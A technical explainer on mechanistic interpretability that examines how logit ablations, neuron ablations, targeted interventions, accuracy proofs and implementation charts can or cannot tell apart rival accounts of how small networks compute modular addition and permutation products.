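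Coverage was similar for S4 (52 of 100 networks) but lower for A5, the group of even permutations of five positions (22 of 100). The ρ-sets of A5 are larger relative to the group, and its networks more often missed pairs. Wu and colleagues also trained with far fewer passes through the data than the earlier teams, and with much weaker pressure towards small weights. They noticed no significant difference in the trained networks, but the 55% figure strictly applies only to their own networks.

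Every network Wu and colleagues examined had both properties the earlier teams reported, including the 45 that the ρ-set account does not describe. In those 45, the neurons use single representations and are constant on cosets, but nobody has yet fully explained how they combine to give the right answer.

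## What does ablating the predicted directions show?

Besides comparing logits, Nanda et al. and Chughtai et al. removed the parts of the network that their proposed algorithms use. In both cases, the loss rose from almost zero to worse than that of a random guess. This is weaker evidence for the algorithms than it looks, because the same ablations would also ruin the predictions of a network that multiplies permutations by comparing cosets instead of multiplying matrices.

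### Restricted and excluded loss

A researcher can ablate the table of logits after the network has computed it, or the last hidden activations, which are the neuron outputs that a linear map turns into logits. They can also ablate earlier weights or activations, such as the embedding, so that at least one nonlinear step follows the ablation.

Researchers commonly measure the restricted loss, keeping only the part that the hypothesis predicts, and the excluded loss, removing only that part. The loss on an input is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives the right answer, so a uniform guess among k answers has a loss of ln k.

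The lookup table and the shared rule for addition modulo 3 both give the right answer a logit of 12 and the others 0 and −3. Subtracting the mean gives 9, −3 and −6. If the hypothesis predicts a multiple of cos(2π(a + b − c)/3), the best fit is 9, −4.5 and −4.5, which leaves a remainder of 0, 1.5 and −1.5.

| What the researcher keeps | Logits | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 9, −3, −6 | 0.0000065 |
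| Predicted part only (restricted) | 9, −4.5, −4.5 | 0.0000027 |
| Remainder only (excluded) | 0, 1.5, −1.5 | 1.74 |

Keeping only the predicted part more than halves the loss, and removing it gives a loss well above the 1.10 of a uniform guess. These results don't confirm that the network adds using cosines, because the lookup table contains no cosines and its numbers are identical to those of the shared rule.

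The same holds for any ablation of the logits. Such an ablation turns a logit table L into another table T(L), and the loss depends only on T(L) and the right answers. If two networks have the same L, they have the same T(L) and therefore the same loss, however different their mechanisms. For the projections these studies use, the losses also agree if the two networks' logits differ by a constant on each input, because the ablated logits then differ by at most a constant on each input. Ablating the logits can therefore show that the predicted part accounts for the network's performance, but not how the network computed that part.

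### The 2023 results

Nanda and colleagues wrote the logits as sums of waves in a and b, then deleted one frequency at a time. Deleting any of the five key frequencies raised the loss significantly, while deleting any other did not raise it. Chughtai and colleagues removed the sign and standard characters from the logits of their main S5 network. Both teams also ablated the last hidden activations.

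| Network and place | Ablation | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 113 | None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Logits | Keep only the five key frequencies | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Last hidden activations | Keep only ten directions | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Last hidden activations | Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |
| S5 | None | 2.38 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Logits | Remove the sign character | 0.0006 |
| Logits | Remove the standard character | 7.23 |
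| Logits | Remove both | 7.60 |
| Last hidden activations | Remove the sign of ab | 0.0009 |
| Last hidden activations | Remove the standard matrix of ab | 7.55 |

A uniform guess would have a loss of 4.73 for addition and 4.79 for S5. The S5 network depends little on the sign, because the standard character alone still gives the right answer the highest logit. The sign alone leaves 60 candidates, so even a perfect sign circuit could not get the loss below ln 60, about 4.09.

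If the remaining logits vary but do not favour the right answer on average, the mean loss is at least ln k, the guessing level, and larger variation raises it. We would therefore expect a loss of 7.60 from a large remainder that carries little information about the answer, so a loss above the guessing level does not mean that the rest of the network computes wrong answers.

Ablating the logits is more informative about training. Nanda and colleagues measured the excluded loss on the training pairs, where a network can succeed by memorising. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, the training and test losses stayed flat, but the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall. The network was shifting from memorised answers to the cosine pattern long before its accuracy on new pairs improved. We can conclude this without knowing how the network produces the pattern,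 because the finding is only about when the pattern appears in the logits.

### Why keeping only the predicted part often helps

The loss falls when a researcher discards everything that the algorithm does not predict. Chughtai and colleagues also saw this in S5, where replacing the logits with the two fitted characters cut the loss by 70%. Much of this improvement would occur for almost any mechanism, although it is natural to infer that the network runs the algorithm imperfectly and the ablation removes noise.

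All input pairs with the same sum have the same right answer. Keeping only the terms that depend on a + b replaces each pair's logits with the average logits over all pairs with that sum. The loss is a convex function of the logits, so the loss of the average logits is never more than the average of the losses. For example, suppose there are two possible answers, and the right one's logit is higher by 1 on one pair and by 3 on another pair with the same sum. The losses are 0.313 and 0.049, with a mean of 0.181. Averaging the logits gives both pairs a difference of 2 and a loss of 0.127. This averaging cannot increase any network's mean loss over all pairs, whatever its mechanism, so the ablation can raise the mean loss only if it also discards some of the functions of a + b.

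The averaging can also turn one algorithm's logits into another's. At each frequency, an ideal Pizza network's logits are the Clock's multiplied by a factor that depends on a − b. That factor averages about 0.64 over the pairs with any given sum. Keeping only the functions of a + b therefore produces the Clock's logits exactly, apart from scale, and strengthens the logits for pairs on which the Pizza is weak.

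The same is true of the S5 circuit that Wu and colleagues described, whose logits fall with the total distance that a⁻¹cb⁻¹ moves five points along a line. Averaging over all pairs with the same product replaces each distance with the average distance between two points. The averaged logit is a constant plus a multiple of the number of fixed positions, which is the standard character up to scale and shift. If the points are evenly spaced with a gap of 1, averaging raises the total distance for a swap of two neighbouring points from 2 to 4. The logits of the nearest wrong answers therefore drop further below the correct answer's, and the restricted loss improves, although this circuit never multiplies 4 × 4 matrices.

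Chughtai and colleagues also measured restricted loss across seven groups, and it had little to do with variance explained. In four feed-forward S5 networks, whose characters explained between 39% and 85% of the logit variance, restriction lowered the average loss from 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.2 × 10⁻⁷. In four transformers for addition modulo 113, the cosines explained more than 90% of the variance, but restriction raised the average loss from 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.021. For addition modulo 118, the average loss rose from 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.255. The paper states that restriction does not affect performance, which is not accurate for addition. Averaging over equal sums cannot cause such an increase over all pairs, so the restriction probably discarded weak frequencies that the networks needed. One bad network out of four could account for each average.

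### Ablating the last hidden activations

Whether an ablation in the last hidden layer has the same limit as a logit ablation depends on how the researcher chooses the directions to ablate.

In the modular addition network, a single matrix almost completely describes the map from the 512 neurons to the logits. Ten directions in neuron space account for that matrix with a residual less than 0.55% of its size. Ablating them removes nearly everything that the output weights pass to the logits, so the loss had to rise to about the level of guessing. This result confirms that the output weights have a rank of about ten, but a network that looked up the ten coefficients in a stored table would give the same result.

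In S5, Chughtai and colleagues treated each neuron as a list of 14,400 outputs, one per input pair. From each list they subtracted everything that the 16 entries of the standard matrix ρ(ab) could account for. Let H be the table of neuron outputs, with one row per input pair, and let Π be this subtraction, which acts on the rows. The unembedding matrix W turns H into the logit table L = HWᵀ, so the ablated logits are

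(ΠH)Wᵀ = Π(HWᵀ) = ΠL

Subtracting from every neuron and then adding up the neurons gives the same logits as adding them up first and then subtracting. The rise in loss from 2.38 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55 therefore depends only on the logits, although the ablation takes place in the hidden layer. This explains why the losses are close to the 7.23 and 0.0006 from ablating the logits directly. Ablating the hidden layer removes a little more because it deletes every pattern built from ρ(ab) instead of one character.

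One test by Nanda and colleagues uses more than the logits. They found 433 neurons whose outputs were close to quadratic combinations of sines and cosines at one frequency, and replaced each of these neurons' outputs with its fitted formula. The loss rose by only 3%. This shows that the formulas describe the neurons' outputs well, but it doesn't show how the attention layer and the neurons produced them.

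### Why the coset account predicts the same damage

Removing ρ(ab) from the S5 network could not favour the matrix account over the coset account, even if we knew nothing about the logits. Under the coset account, the network computes facts of the form "ab sends position i to position j". Each fact is a function of ab that equals 1 on one coset and 0 elsewhere.

Stander and colleagues prove that a function marking one coset of a subgroup involves only the irreducible representations that appear in the permutation representation on the cosets. This permutation representation consists of the matrices that describe how the group rearranges the cosets. For a subgroup of S5 that fixes one position, the irreducible representations are the trivial and standard ones. After we subtract its average of 1/5, each of the 25 facts therefore lies entirely within the 16 dimensions that Chughtai and colleagues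 removed. The ablation replaces every fact with the constant 1/5, so a network that relied on these facts would fail completely.

The lemma allows some cosets to fall outside the standard representation. For instance, the function that marks a 20-element subgroup of S5 lies entirely in a five-dimensional representation. A network that relied on the cosets of that subgroup would still work after ρ(ab) for the standard representation was removed. But the weights of Chughtai and colleagues' main network contained almost nothing except the sign and standard representations, so this exception does not help distinguish the accounts in that network.

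We can also check the coset account against the hidden activations in more detail, using the worked neuron that tests whether ab sends 5 to 1. If b sends 5 to k and a sends j to 1, the neuron outputs ReLU(2(k − j)), which equals (k − j) + |k − j|. The variance of this output over all input pairs is 5.44. For a given product, the average output is 0 if the product sends 5 to 1 and 2 otherwise, which contributes a variance of 0.64, or 11.8% of the total. The parts that depend on a alone and on b alone contribute 2.112 each. The table compares these contributions, as shares of the total variance, with the shares that Chughtai and colleagues measured in the neurons devoted to the standard representation.

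| Share of variance | a alone | b alone | ab | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked coset neuron | 38.8% | 38.8% | 11.8% | 10.6% |
| Measured neurons | 39.6% | 37.1% | 11.3% | 12.1% |

Chughtai and colleagues suggested that the remainder is a byproduct of multiplying matrices with a single ReLU. But a neuron that only compares positions has almost the same profile, so these percentages are not evidence for matrix multiplication over the coset account. The exact shares depend on how the neuron's numbers are spaced, so the close match does not prove that the trained neurons use even spacing.

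Chughtai and colleagues also found that removing the terms in ρ(a) and ρ(b) from the neurons did not change the loss. They took this as a sign that the network uses only the product, as their algorithm requires. But the complete circuit that Wu and colleagues described has the same property. If we fix a and c and let b run through all the permutations, a⁻¹cb⁻¹ also runs through all of them, so the average logit is the same for every a. The terms in a alone and the terms in b alone both cancel before they reach the logits.

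### Removing whole neurons

Stander and colleagues ablated whole neurons instead of directions. In their 128 S5 networks, they deleted the neurons whose ratio of within-coset variance to total variance was above a threshold, then measured accuracy.

With the threshold at 1, accuracy did not change in 126 of the networks and fell to 99% and 98% in the other two. This is a weak test, because fewer than 1% of neurons had a ratio of 1 or more, so the deletion removed on average only about one of the 128 neurons in each network.

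Lower thresholds are more informative. At 10⁻⁵ the median network lost 24 neurons, yet at least three quarters of the networks kept an accuracy of 100%. At 10⁻⁷ the median network lost 42 neurons and accuracy collapsed in many networks, although median accuracy was still 100%. The neurons that follow cosets most exactly therefore account for most of the performance. But each of these neurons also uses a single irreducible representation, so deleting the others doesn't show whether the remaining neurons compare cosets or multiply matrices.

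How many neurons a network can lose also depends on how it was trained. *Grokking Can Be Steered* compared ordinary training for addition modulo 31 with a modified rule that gives every first-layer neuron a learning signal of equal size. Both rules led to the same cosine-based computation, but the modified rule spread it almost evenly over all 256 neurons. When the researchers deleted the neurons with the smallest outgoing weights first, the ordinary network stayed above 90% accuracy until it had lost 62% of its neurons, and the evenly spread network until it had lost 20%. When they instead deleted the most damaging neuron at each step, accuracy fell below half after 23 deletions in the ordinary network and 61 in the evenly spread one.

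### Random directions and the unexplained remainder

A drop in accuracy means little without a comparison, since removing any large part of a network may damage it. "Grokking Can Be Steered" controls for this by also testing random frequencies. The researchers ranked the 15 frequencies modulo 31 by their strength in the first-layer weights, then kept or removed either the strongest few or the same number chosen at random. The table gives test accuracy for ordinary training, averaged over five networks.

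| Number of frequencies | Keep strongest | Keep random | Remove strongest | Remove random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23% | 10% | 83% | 94% |
| 4 | 57% | 21% | 44% | 83% |
| 6 | 86% | 40% | 19% | 62% |
| 8 | 97% | 58% | 6% | 44% |

Removing six random frequencies lowers accuracy by more than a third, to 62%, so a researcher who removed only the six strongest would overestimate their special role. The evidence for that role is the gap between 62% and the 19% left after removing the six strongest. In the evenly spread networks the gap was smaller, with 46% accuracy after removing the strongest frequencies and 71% after removing random ones.

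This ablation acts on the first layer's input weights, and two ReLU layers follow, so the logits alone don't determine its outcome. However, the Clock and the Pizza both need the same input frequencies, so the ablation should damage either one. An early ablation can distinguish them only if they would fail in different patterns. For example, when Zhong and colleagues kept a single circle, accuracy vanished at particular values of a − b.

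Another control is to measure the effect of the unexplained remainder instead of assuming it is noise. Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, trained one-layer transformers on several operations modulo 97. They split the logits into the key frequencies, the other frequencies, and a residual that no frequency term captured. The table gives the loss on the training pairs for different combinations of these parts.

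| Parts of the logits kept | Addition | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Key frequencies only | 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.714 |
| Key and other frequencies | 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.558 |
| Key frequencies and residual | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Other frequencies and residual | 5.38 | 21.9 |

Removing the key frequencies severely damages performance on both addition and subtraction, so a researcher who measured only the excluded loss would conclude that the frequency account works equally well for both. But the restricted loss shows that the addition network does better without the residual, while the subtraction network needs it.

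Subtraction is addition with b replaced by −b, so it is surprising that the residual matters so much. By the same averaging argument, if the subtraction network's loss is also small on new pairs, keeping all the functions of a − b and nothing else could not raise the loss to 0.558. The frequency terms that Furuta and colleagues kept must therefore differ from that complete set. Their result shows that the residual matters under their choice of terms, but it doesn't rule out a rotation algorithm for subtraction.

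### When other parts compensate

As discussed above, the damage from an ablation can be consistent with several mechanisms. Ablating an important component may also do little damage, because later layers change their behaviour in response.

McGrath and colleagues studied this in a 7-billion-parameter language model with 1,209 factual prompts. They compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is how much the top answer's logit would change if the layer's contribution were removed and every other layer's output stayed the same. The total effect is the actual change after the later layers recompute their outputs. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although we would expect it to be at least as large because an ablation can also break later computations.

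In one example, ablating the attention part of layer 18 caused attention in layer 20 to raise the top answer's logit more than before. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower that logit, also compensated by lowering it less. Together, these responses restored about 70% of the lost logit in the middle layers. At that rate, ablating a layer that directly adds 2 to the right answer's logit would reduce that logit by only about 0.6.

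A total effect of zero can arise in two ways. Suppose one component outputs x, which is normally u, and a later component adds f to it. If f is normally 0 but becomes u when x is ablated to 0, the output is u either way, even though x normally supplies all of it. If f always equals −x, the output is always 0 because the later component cancels whatever x contributes.

An earlier study of another language model attributed such backup behaviour to dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues' model was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the only cause.

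Self-repair cannot affect neuron ablations in the S5 networks with one hidden layer. Only a linear map follows the neurons, so no later component can compensate for an ablation, and its direct and total effects are equal. In the modular addition transformer, ReLU neurons follow the attention layer and could in principle compensate for changes to it.

### Setting a neuron to zero or replacing its value

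The result of an ablation can also depend on what replaces the original value. Zero ablation sets a neuron's output to zero. Mean ablation uses the neuron's average output, and resampling uses its output on another input.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found a case in which these methods disagree completely. He gave Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, ten two-option questions about capital cities. For each question he selected 12 neurons, mainly by how much setting them to zero reduced the margin (the right answer's logit minus the other option's). Zeroing all 12 cut the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The effects of individual neurons added up almost perfectly and carried over to rephrased questions and to ten new ones.

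But when Yavuz replaced the same neurons' outputs with their values from other capital questions, the margin hardly changed. The outputs were nearly constant, with a typical size of about 2.5 and a variation of only about 0.1 between questions. Zero ablation had therefore removed a steady signal that the model relies on for all these questions, not information about any particular city.

Resampling is usually the more relevant test of a hypothesis about an algorithm, because the algorithm's intermediate quantities change with the input. The choice of ablation method matters in small networks too. A ReLU neuron's output is never negative, so every neuron that sometimes fires has a positive average, and setting its output to zero removes a constant as well as information. The coset neuron in the worked example has an average output of 1.6. But replacing values with zeros and replacing them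 with their average can give similar results. In the modular addition transformer, Nanda and colleagues ablated the path that carries information around the ReLU neurons. The loss rose to 9.1 × 10⁻⁷ with zeros and 7.3 × 10⁻⁷ with the average, and accuracy was unchanged either way.

Resampling can push the network towards a wrong answer instead of only removing information, and the effect depends on which input supplies the replacement value. McGrath and colleagues therefore drew replacement values from 15 different prompts for each ablation.

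### Different neurons with the same effect

In a second experiment, Yavuz tested whether the neurons that change an answer are the only ones that could. He used questions that require two steps, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The answer is Scar, and the intermediate answer is Simba. For each question, he selected 12 neurons and gave them the values they take when the model is asked only who the main character is. In three language models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while changing random neurons never did.

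Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. For the *Lion King* question, four neurons were enough to change the preferred answer in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the preferred answer. In those cases, a researcher who reported only one subset would have missed other neurons that could also change it.

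Non-overlapping subsets were much more common when the model was unsure. They existed in 13 of 15 cases with an original margin below 4, but in only 4 of 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after looking at some of the data, so the exact size of the difference is tentative. The pattern makes sense, though, because overturning a small margin takes fewer neurons.

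## Which interventions can separate mechanisms that share their logits?

If two mechanisms give the same logits on every input, an experiment can separate them only by changing or recording something inside the network. Many changes still don't separate them, because both mechanisms would give the same result. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that an intervention can show that a component matters without showing what it does. They recommend working out what each rival account predicts, then choosing an intervention for which the predictions differ.

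### Finding a change on which the accounts disagree

A Pizza network that doubles angles exactly and rescales the result to length 1 gives the same logits as the Clock for 1 + 3 on a 12-hour clock. Both networks place 1 at an angle of 30° and 3 at 90°. The table shows what each network computes if we change the point for 1.

| Change to the point for 1 | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120°, answer 4 | 120°, answer 4 |
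| Move it to the opposite side of the circle | 300°, answer 10 | 300°, answer 10 |
| Double its distance from the centre | 120°, answer 4 | 98°, answer 3 |

Doubling one point's distance from the centre separates the two networks. The Clock multiplies the two points, so their product moves farther from the centre but keeps the same angle. The Pizza takes their midpoint, which moves towards the point that was moved outwards. Moving the point to the opposite side instead has a large effect, but it doesn't separate the networks because the effect is the same in both.

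Separating the accounts sometimes takes two interventions. Hu and colleagues give an example from research on mice. While a mouse waits to make a movement, neurons in a motor region on both sides of its brain show activity that predicts the movement. Each side might sustain this activity alone, or the two sides might support each other. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, the activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, it had not recovered by the end of the wait. Together, the results suggest that an intact side can restore the other.

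Researchers should also write down their predictions before they see the results, because with enough measurements, some will seem to fit their hypothesis. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in language models' mathematics, recorded six predictions for each model, each with a numerical pass mark, before computing anything on the held-out data. It then reported every outcome, including the failures.

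### The S5 interventions and a control

Stander and colleagues tested the coset account by changing 128 trained S5 networks. In the worked example, a neuron receives 6 − 2j from a and 2k − 6 from b, where a sends position j to 1 and b sends position 5 to k. The two numbers cancel exactly when ab sends 5 to 1. From this picture, Stander and colleagues expected the following:

- **Swapping the input tables.** If the network looks up a in the table for b and vice versa, accuracy should collapse, because the two tables record different kinds of coset.
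- **Reversing signs.** Reversing the numbers from both a and b should do no harm, because they still cancel for the same products. Reversing only those from a changes the neuron's input from 2(k − j) to 2(k + j − 6), which is zero for the wrong combinations.
- **Replacing ReLU with the absolute value.** The neuron would then output 2|k − j|, which is zero only when ab sends 5 to 1, so the loss should fall.
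- **Adding noise to the neurons.** If zero is the neurons' threshold for coset membership, the direction in which the noise shifts their inputs should matter.

After the results matched, Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on 128 networks for addition modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, the group's only subgroups are zero alone and the whole group, so these networks cannot add by sorting numbers into cosets, and the coset account is false for them. The table compares the two sets of results.

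| Change | S5 accuracy | S5 loss | Modulo 53 accuracy | Modulo 53 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.55% | 0.071 |
| Swap the input tables | 1% | 4.76 | 3.85% | 4.15 |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.69% | 0.066 |
| Reverse the sign for a | 0% | 22.39 | 0% | 17.2 |
| Reverse the sign for b | 0% | 22.36 | 0% | 17.2 |
| Absolute value for ReLU | 100% | 3.69 × 10⁻¹³ | 99.88% | 0.0045 |
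| Weak noise, mean 0 | 99.99% | 2.96 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.51% | 0.075 |
| Noise, mean 0 | 97.8% | 0.0017 | 76.9% | 0.83 |
| Noise, mean 1 | 88% | 0.029 | 49.8% | 1.79 |
| Noise, mean −1 | 98% | 0.0021 | 83.2% | 0.78 |

Wu and colleagues trained their networks for less time, which explains the higher starting loss. Every substantial effect has the same direction in both groups.

### Why a false account passes the same tests

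Swapping the tables would damage almost any network of this design. During training, the layer after the tables adapts to each table separately, so a swap gives it vectors it wasn't trained to process. This happened even for addition, where the order of the inputs doesn't affect the right answer.

The sign reversals have the same effect under every account. Under the matrix account, reversing the sign of ρ(a) reverses the sign of ρ(a)ρ(b) and of every trace, so the right answer gets the lowest logit instead of the highest. Reversing both matrices leaves the product unchanged. In the ρ-set circuit for the standard representation, reversing the numbers from a replaces the distances |v_r(i) − vᵢ| with |v_r(i) + vᵢ|. Their total is largest when r is the identity, so the right answer again gets the lowest logit. In modular addition, reversing one input moves its point to the opposite side of the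 circle at every frequency, which also reverses the preference for the right answer. Every account therefore predicts that reversing one input gives 0% accuracy and a loss far above the guessing level, which is 4.79 for S5 and 3.97 for addition modulo 53.

The absolute-value result is weaker evidence against the matrix account than Stander and colleagues thought. They considered it especially telling because the matrix account does not predict it, but in a network with one hidden layer, any algorithm must combine the inputs through the absolute-value part of ReLU. ReLU(x) equals x/2 + |x|/2, and the x/2 part only adds a number that depends on a and c to one that depends on b and c. Neither number contains any information about ab, because for a fixed a the product can be any permutation. Wu and colleagues show that in their circuit the x/2 parts cancel completely, so using |x| instead of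 ReLU roughly doubles the logits.

Doubling the logits approximately squares a small loss, apart from a factor that depends on how many wrong answers come close to the correct one. Squaring 0.071 gives 0.0050, close to the loss of 0.0045 that the modulo-53 networks reached. Squaring 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ gives 3.9 × 10⁻¹², about ten times the loss that the S5 networks reached. These losses are averages over many networks, so the agreement can only be rough.

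The absolute-value result does not count against the matrix account. Chughtai and colleagues never specified how the ReLU neurons multiply matrices, so their account predicted neither that result nor its opposite.

The noise results probably reflect a general property of ReLU. Shifting a neuron's input down makes ReLU more likely to zero out the noise, and shifting it up lets more noise through. In the modulo-53 networks, noise with a mean of −1 did less damage than noise with a mean of 0.

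The control does not rule out the approximate cosets that McCracken and colleagues described, which are groups of neighbouring points on a frequency's circle. A network for addition modulo 53 can still use these. If the interventions detect this broader kind of coset in both S5 and addition modulo 53, they would support only the broader property, not the exact cancellation that Stander and colleagues described.

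*Phantom Evidence* (2026), a paper on false positives in AI-assisted science, defines the strength of a result as its probability if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. If a method picks the right one of 100 options 90% of the time, and a control without the proposed cause does so 1% of the time, the ratio is 90. If the control succeeds just as often, the ratio is 1 and the result is no evidence for the hypothesis.

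The S5 interventions have a ratio close to 1 on this measure. Recording the predictions in advance would not have raised it, because the rival accounts made the same correct predictions. If the predictions had failed, however, the tests could have produced strong evidence against the coset account.

Doubling the numbers from a, instead of reversing them, might be more informative. If the network multiplied matrices exactly, this would double the right answer's lead over the other answers. But in the ρ-set circuit with points at 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, the lead over the nearest wrong answers would fall from 1 to 0, because the right answer and the one that swaps the first two points would both have a penalty of 3. However, this test is fair only if the matrix account requires exact multiplication. All three teams agree that the networks multiply signs with the formula 1 − |s − t|, which also fails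 if s doubles. A network could multiply matrices in a similarly limited way, so the matrix account needs a more precise description of the ReLU step before any intervention can test it properly.

### Turning an account into an accuracy proof

An accuracy proof tests an explanation of a network without changing the network. The researcher uses the explanation to prove a minimum accuracy with less computation than running the network on every input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) developed the method on small transformers that find the largest of several numbers. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes how the method grades an explanation by how close the guaranteed accuracy is to the true accuracy and how little computation the proof needs.

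Wu and colleagues wrote programs that do this for S5. Each program takes the network's weights and an account of what each neuron does. It must never overstate the accuracy, even if the account is wrong. The program follows these steps:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the account exactly.
2. Find the margin, a lower limit on how far the right answer's logit exceeds every wrong answer's in the idealised network.
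3. Use the weights to find an upper limit on the distance, meaning how much a wrong answer could gain on the right one when we replace the idealised network with the real one.
4. Count the input pairs for which the margin is larger than the distance.

For example, if the right answer's logit leads by 5 in the idealised network and a wrong answer can gain at most 3 on it in the real network, the right answer must still lead by at least 2. If a wrong answer might gain 6, the program cannot count that pair as correct, even if the real network answers it correctly.

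The ρ-set account saves time because its idealised logits depend only on a⁻¹cb⁻¹. The margin is therefore the same for all 14,400 pairs, so one run of the idealised network is enough to find it. In theory, the number of operations for the whole proof grows with the square of the group's size, compared with the cube for running every input. The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, and running every input took 2.20 seconds.

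Across 100 S5 networks, the ρ-set account guaranteed an average accuracy of 50.4%, but the guarantee was at least 95% for 45 networks and 0% for about half. The average was 91.7% for the 55 networks that the account may describe, which implies that the other 45 got essentially no guarantee. The coset account guaranteed 0% for every network.

A successful proof is strong evidence for the account, because it requires the real weights to be close to those of the idealised network. A wrong account is much less likely to pass this test by accident than to pass the S5 interventions. But the proof's conclusion is only about accuracy, so it cannot show that every detail of the idealised network matters.

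### Why a failed proof is weak evidence

A guarantee of at least 0% accuracy is compatible with a perfect network and a true account of it. A program that always returned 0% would satisfy the rule against overstating accuracy, but we would learn nothing about the network from it. The guarantee can be this low because the account is false, because it is true but leaves out details, or because the program makes unnecessarily pessimistic assumptions.

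The coset account doesn't specify the five numbers that a neuron receives from a, so the program counts only each coset test's smallest output on a wrong product. In the worked example, the pair of neurons outputs 2, 4, 6 or 8 when ab does not send 5 to 1. The average is 4, but the program counts only 2. The coset account also omits the bias, which turned out to be large, so Wu and colleagues trained new networks without a bias to test the account more fairly. The guarantee was still 0%, perhaps because the unembedding weights had absorbed the missing bias.

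The idealised coset networks had a positive margin, but the limit on the distance was much larger. Wu and colleagues concede that some of their assumptions may have been too pessimistic, and point out that turning an informal account into a proof always involves informal choices.

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* identifies small errors without any pattern as a major obstacle to such proofs. Suppose each of 128 neurons deviates from the mechanistic account enough to change a logit difference by 0.1 in either direction. If the signs are random, the total change is typically about 1.1. A worst-case proof without information about the signs has to allow for 12.8, which could exceed even a large margin.

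A failed proof can reveal gaps in our understanding of a network. Wu and colleagues tried and failed to prove a useful guarantee for some of their networks, and so discovered that they did not fully understand those networks.

### Comparing the changes that each mechanism permits

Lžičař requires researchers to specify, before they compare mechanisms, which internal numbers can change and how these changes affect the logits. Lžičař calls this specification an implementation chart. The researcher then counts the independent ways small changes can alter the predictions.

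For addition modulo p, a lookup table stores p logits for each of the p² input pairs. Adding the same constant to all p logits for a pair does not change the softmax output, so only p − 1 degrees of freedom per pair affect the output, or p²(p − 1) in total. With p = 5, this is 25 × 4 = 100.

The shared rule stores only p numbers, one for each possible remainder of c − a − b. Raising all of them equally shifts every logit by the same amount and changes no prediction, so p − 1 independent changes remain. When p = 5, the shared rule allows four independent changes and the lookup table allows 25 times as many, even though both mechanisms can start from the same logits.

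Lžičař proves a more general formula for mechanisms that share numbers because of a symmetry. Adding s to a, t to b and s + t to c leaves c − a − b unchanged. For p = 5, these shifts divide the 125 combinations of input pair and answer into five sets of 25, one for each remainder when c − a − b is divided by 5. They can also turn any input pair into any other, so the 25 input pairs form a single set. The number of independent changes is the number of sets of combinations minus the number of sets of input pairs, or 5 − 1 = 4.

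The number of independent changes can differ from the number of parameters. If the shared rule stored each number as the sum of two others, it would have ten adjustable numbers but still only four independent changes. The count also depends on which changes we allow. If we could alter the shared rule's result separately for each input pair, the count would rise to 100. Lžičař shows that the predictions alone do not restrict the count, since for p = 5 we can choose a family of changes with any number of dimensions up to 100.

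He also measured these counts in trained networks. For p = 5, an ordinary network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons permitted 100 independent changes, and a network whose design forced it to share a rule permitted four. Both had perfect accuracy. For p = 11, the counts were 1,210 and 10. These counts all match the formulas, but for p = 5 and p = 7, networks with random, untrained weights gave the same counts. The count therefore depends on the network's design and the changes the researcher allows, and it does not reveal which algorithm training produced. An ordinary network could learn to add by rotation and still permit 100 changes, because adjusting its thousands of weights could alter each answer separately.

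### A test on transformers with known mechanisms

To test whether charts can identify the right internal variables, Lžičař used Tracr, a compiler that translates short programs into transformer weights. He wrote two programs that detect whether the previous letter is "a" and the current letter is "b". One checks the pair directly, and the other checks each letter and combines the results. Both give the same output at all 98 positions in the 30 possible sequences of one to four letters.

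The compiler shows which pair of directions carries each intermediate variable. Lžičař chose four intermediate computations, ablated the correct pair for each, and recorded how the logits changed. Each ablation altered the output at 17 of the 98 positions. He then tried to reproduce these changes by strengthening or weakening the two directions of a candidate pair independently. He fitted the two strengths on three quarters of the sequences and measured the error on the rest. An error of 0 is a perfect prediction, and an error of 1 is as large as the ablation's effect.

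| Intermediate variable | Correct pair | Best wrong pair named by the compiler | Best of 500 random pairs | Median random pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct program: previous letter | 0 | 0.691 | 0.057 | 0.601 |
| Combined program: previous letter | 0 | 0.691 | 0.030 | 0.606 |
| Combined program: current letter is b | about 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.674 | 0.058 | 0.674 |
| Combined program: previous letter is a | about 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.691 | 0.009 | 0.586 |

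The correct pair had an advantage because the effect to be explained came from ablating that pair. The stronger evidence is that all the wrong named pairs did badly. Some random pairs came close, with errors below 1%, but none matched the correct pair.

Two negative controls show how much this result depends on where and how the researcher intervenes. In one, the intervention was at the final output of each program, and all 500 random pairs tied with the correct one. This is probably because the final output has only two possible values, yes and no, so two adjustable strengths can reproduce almost any effect on it. Intervening there has the same weakness as comparing logits, because it comes after the steps that distinguish the mechanisms.

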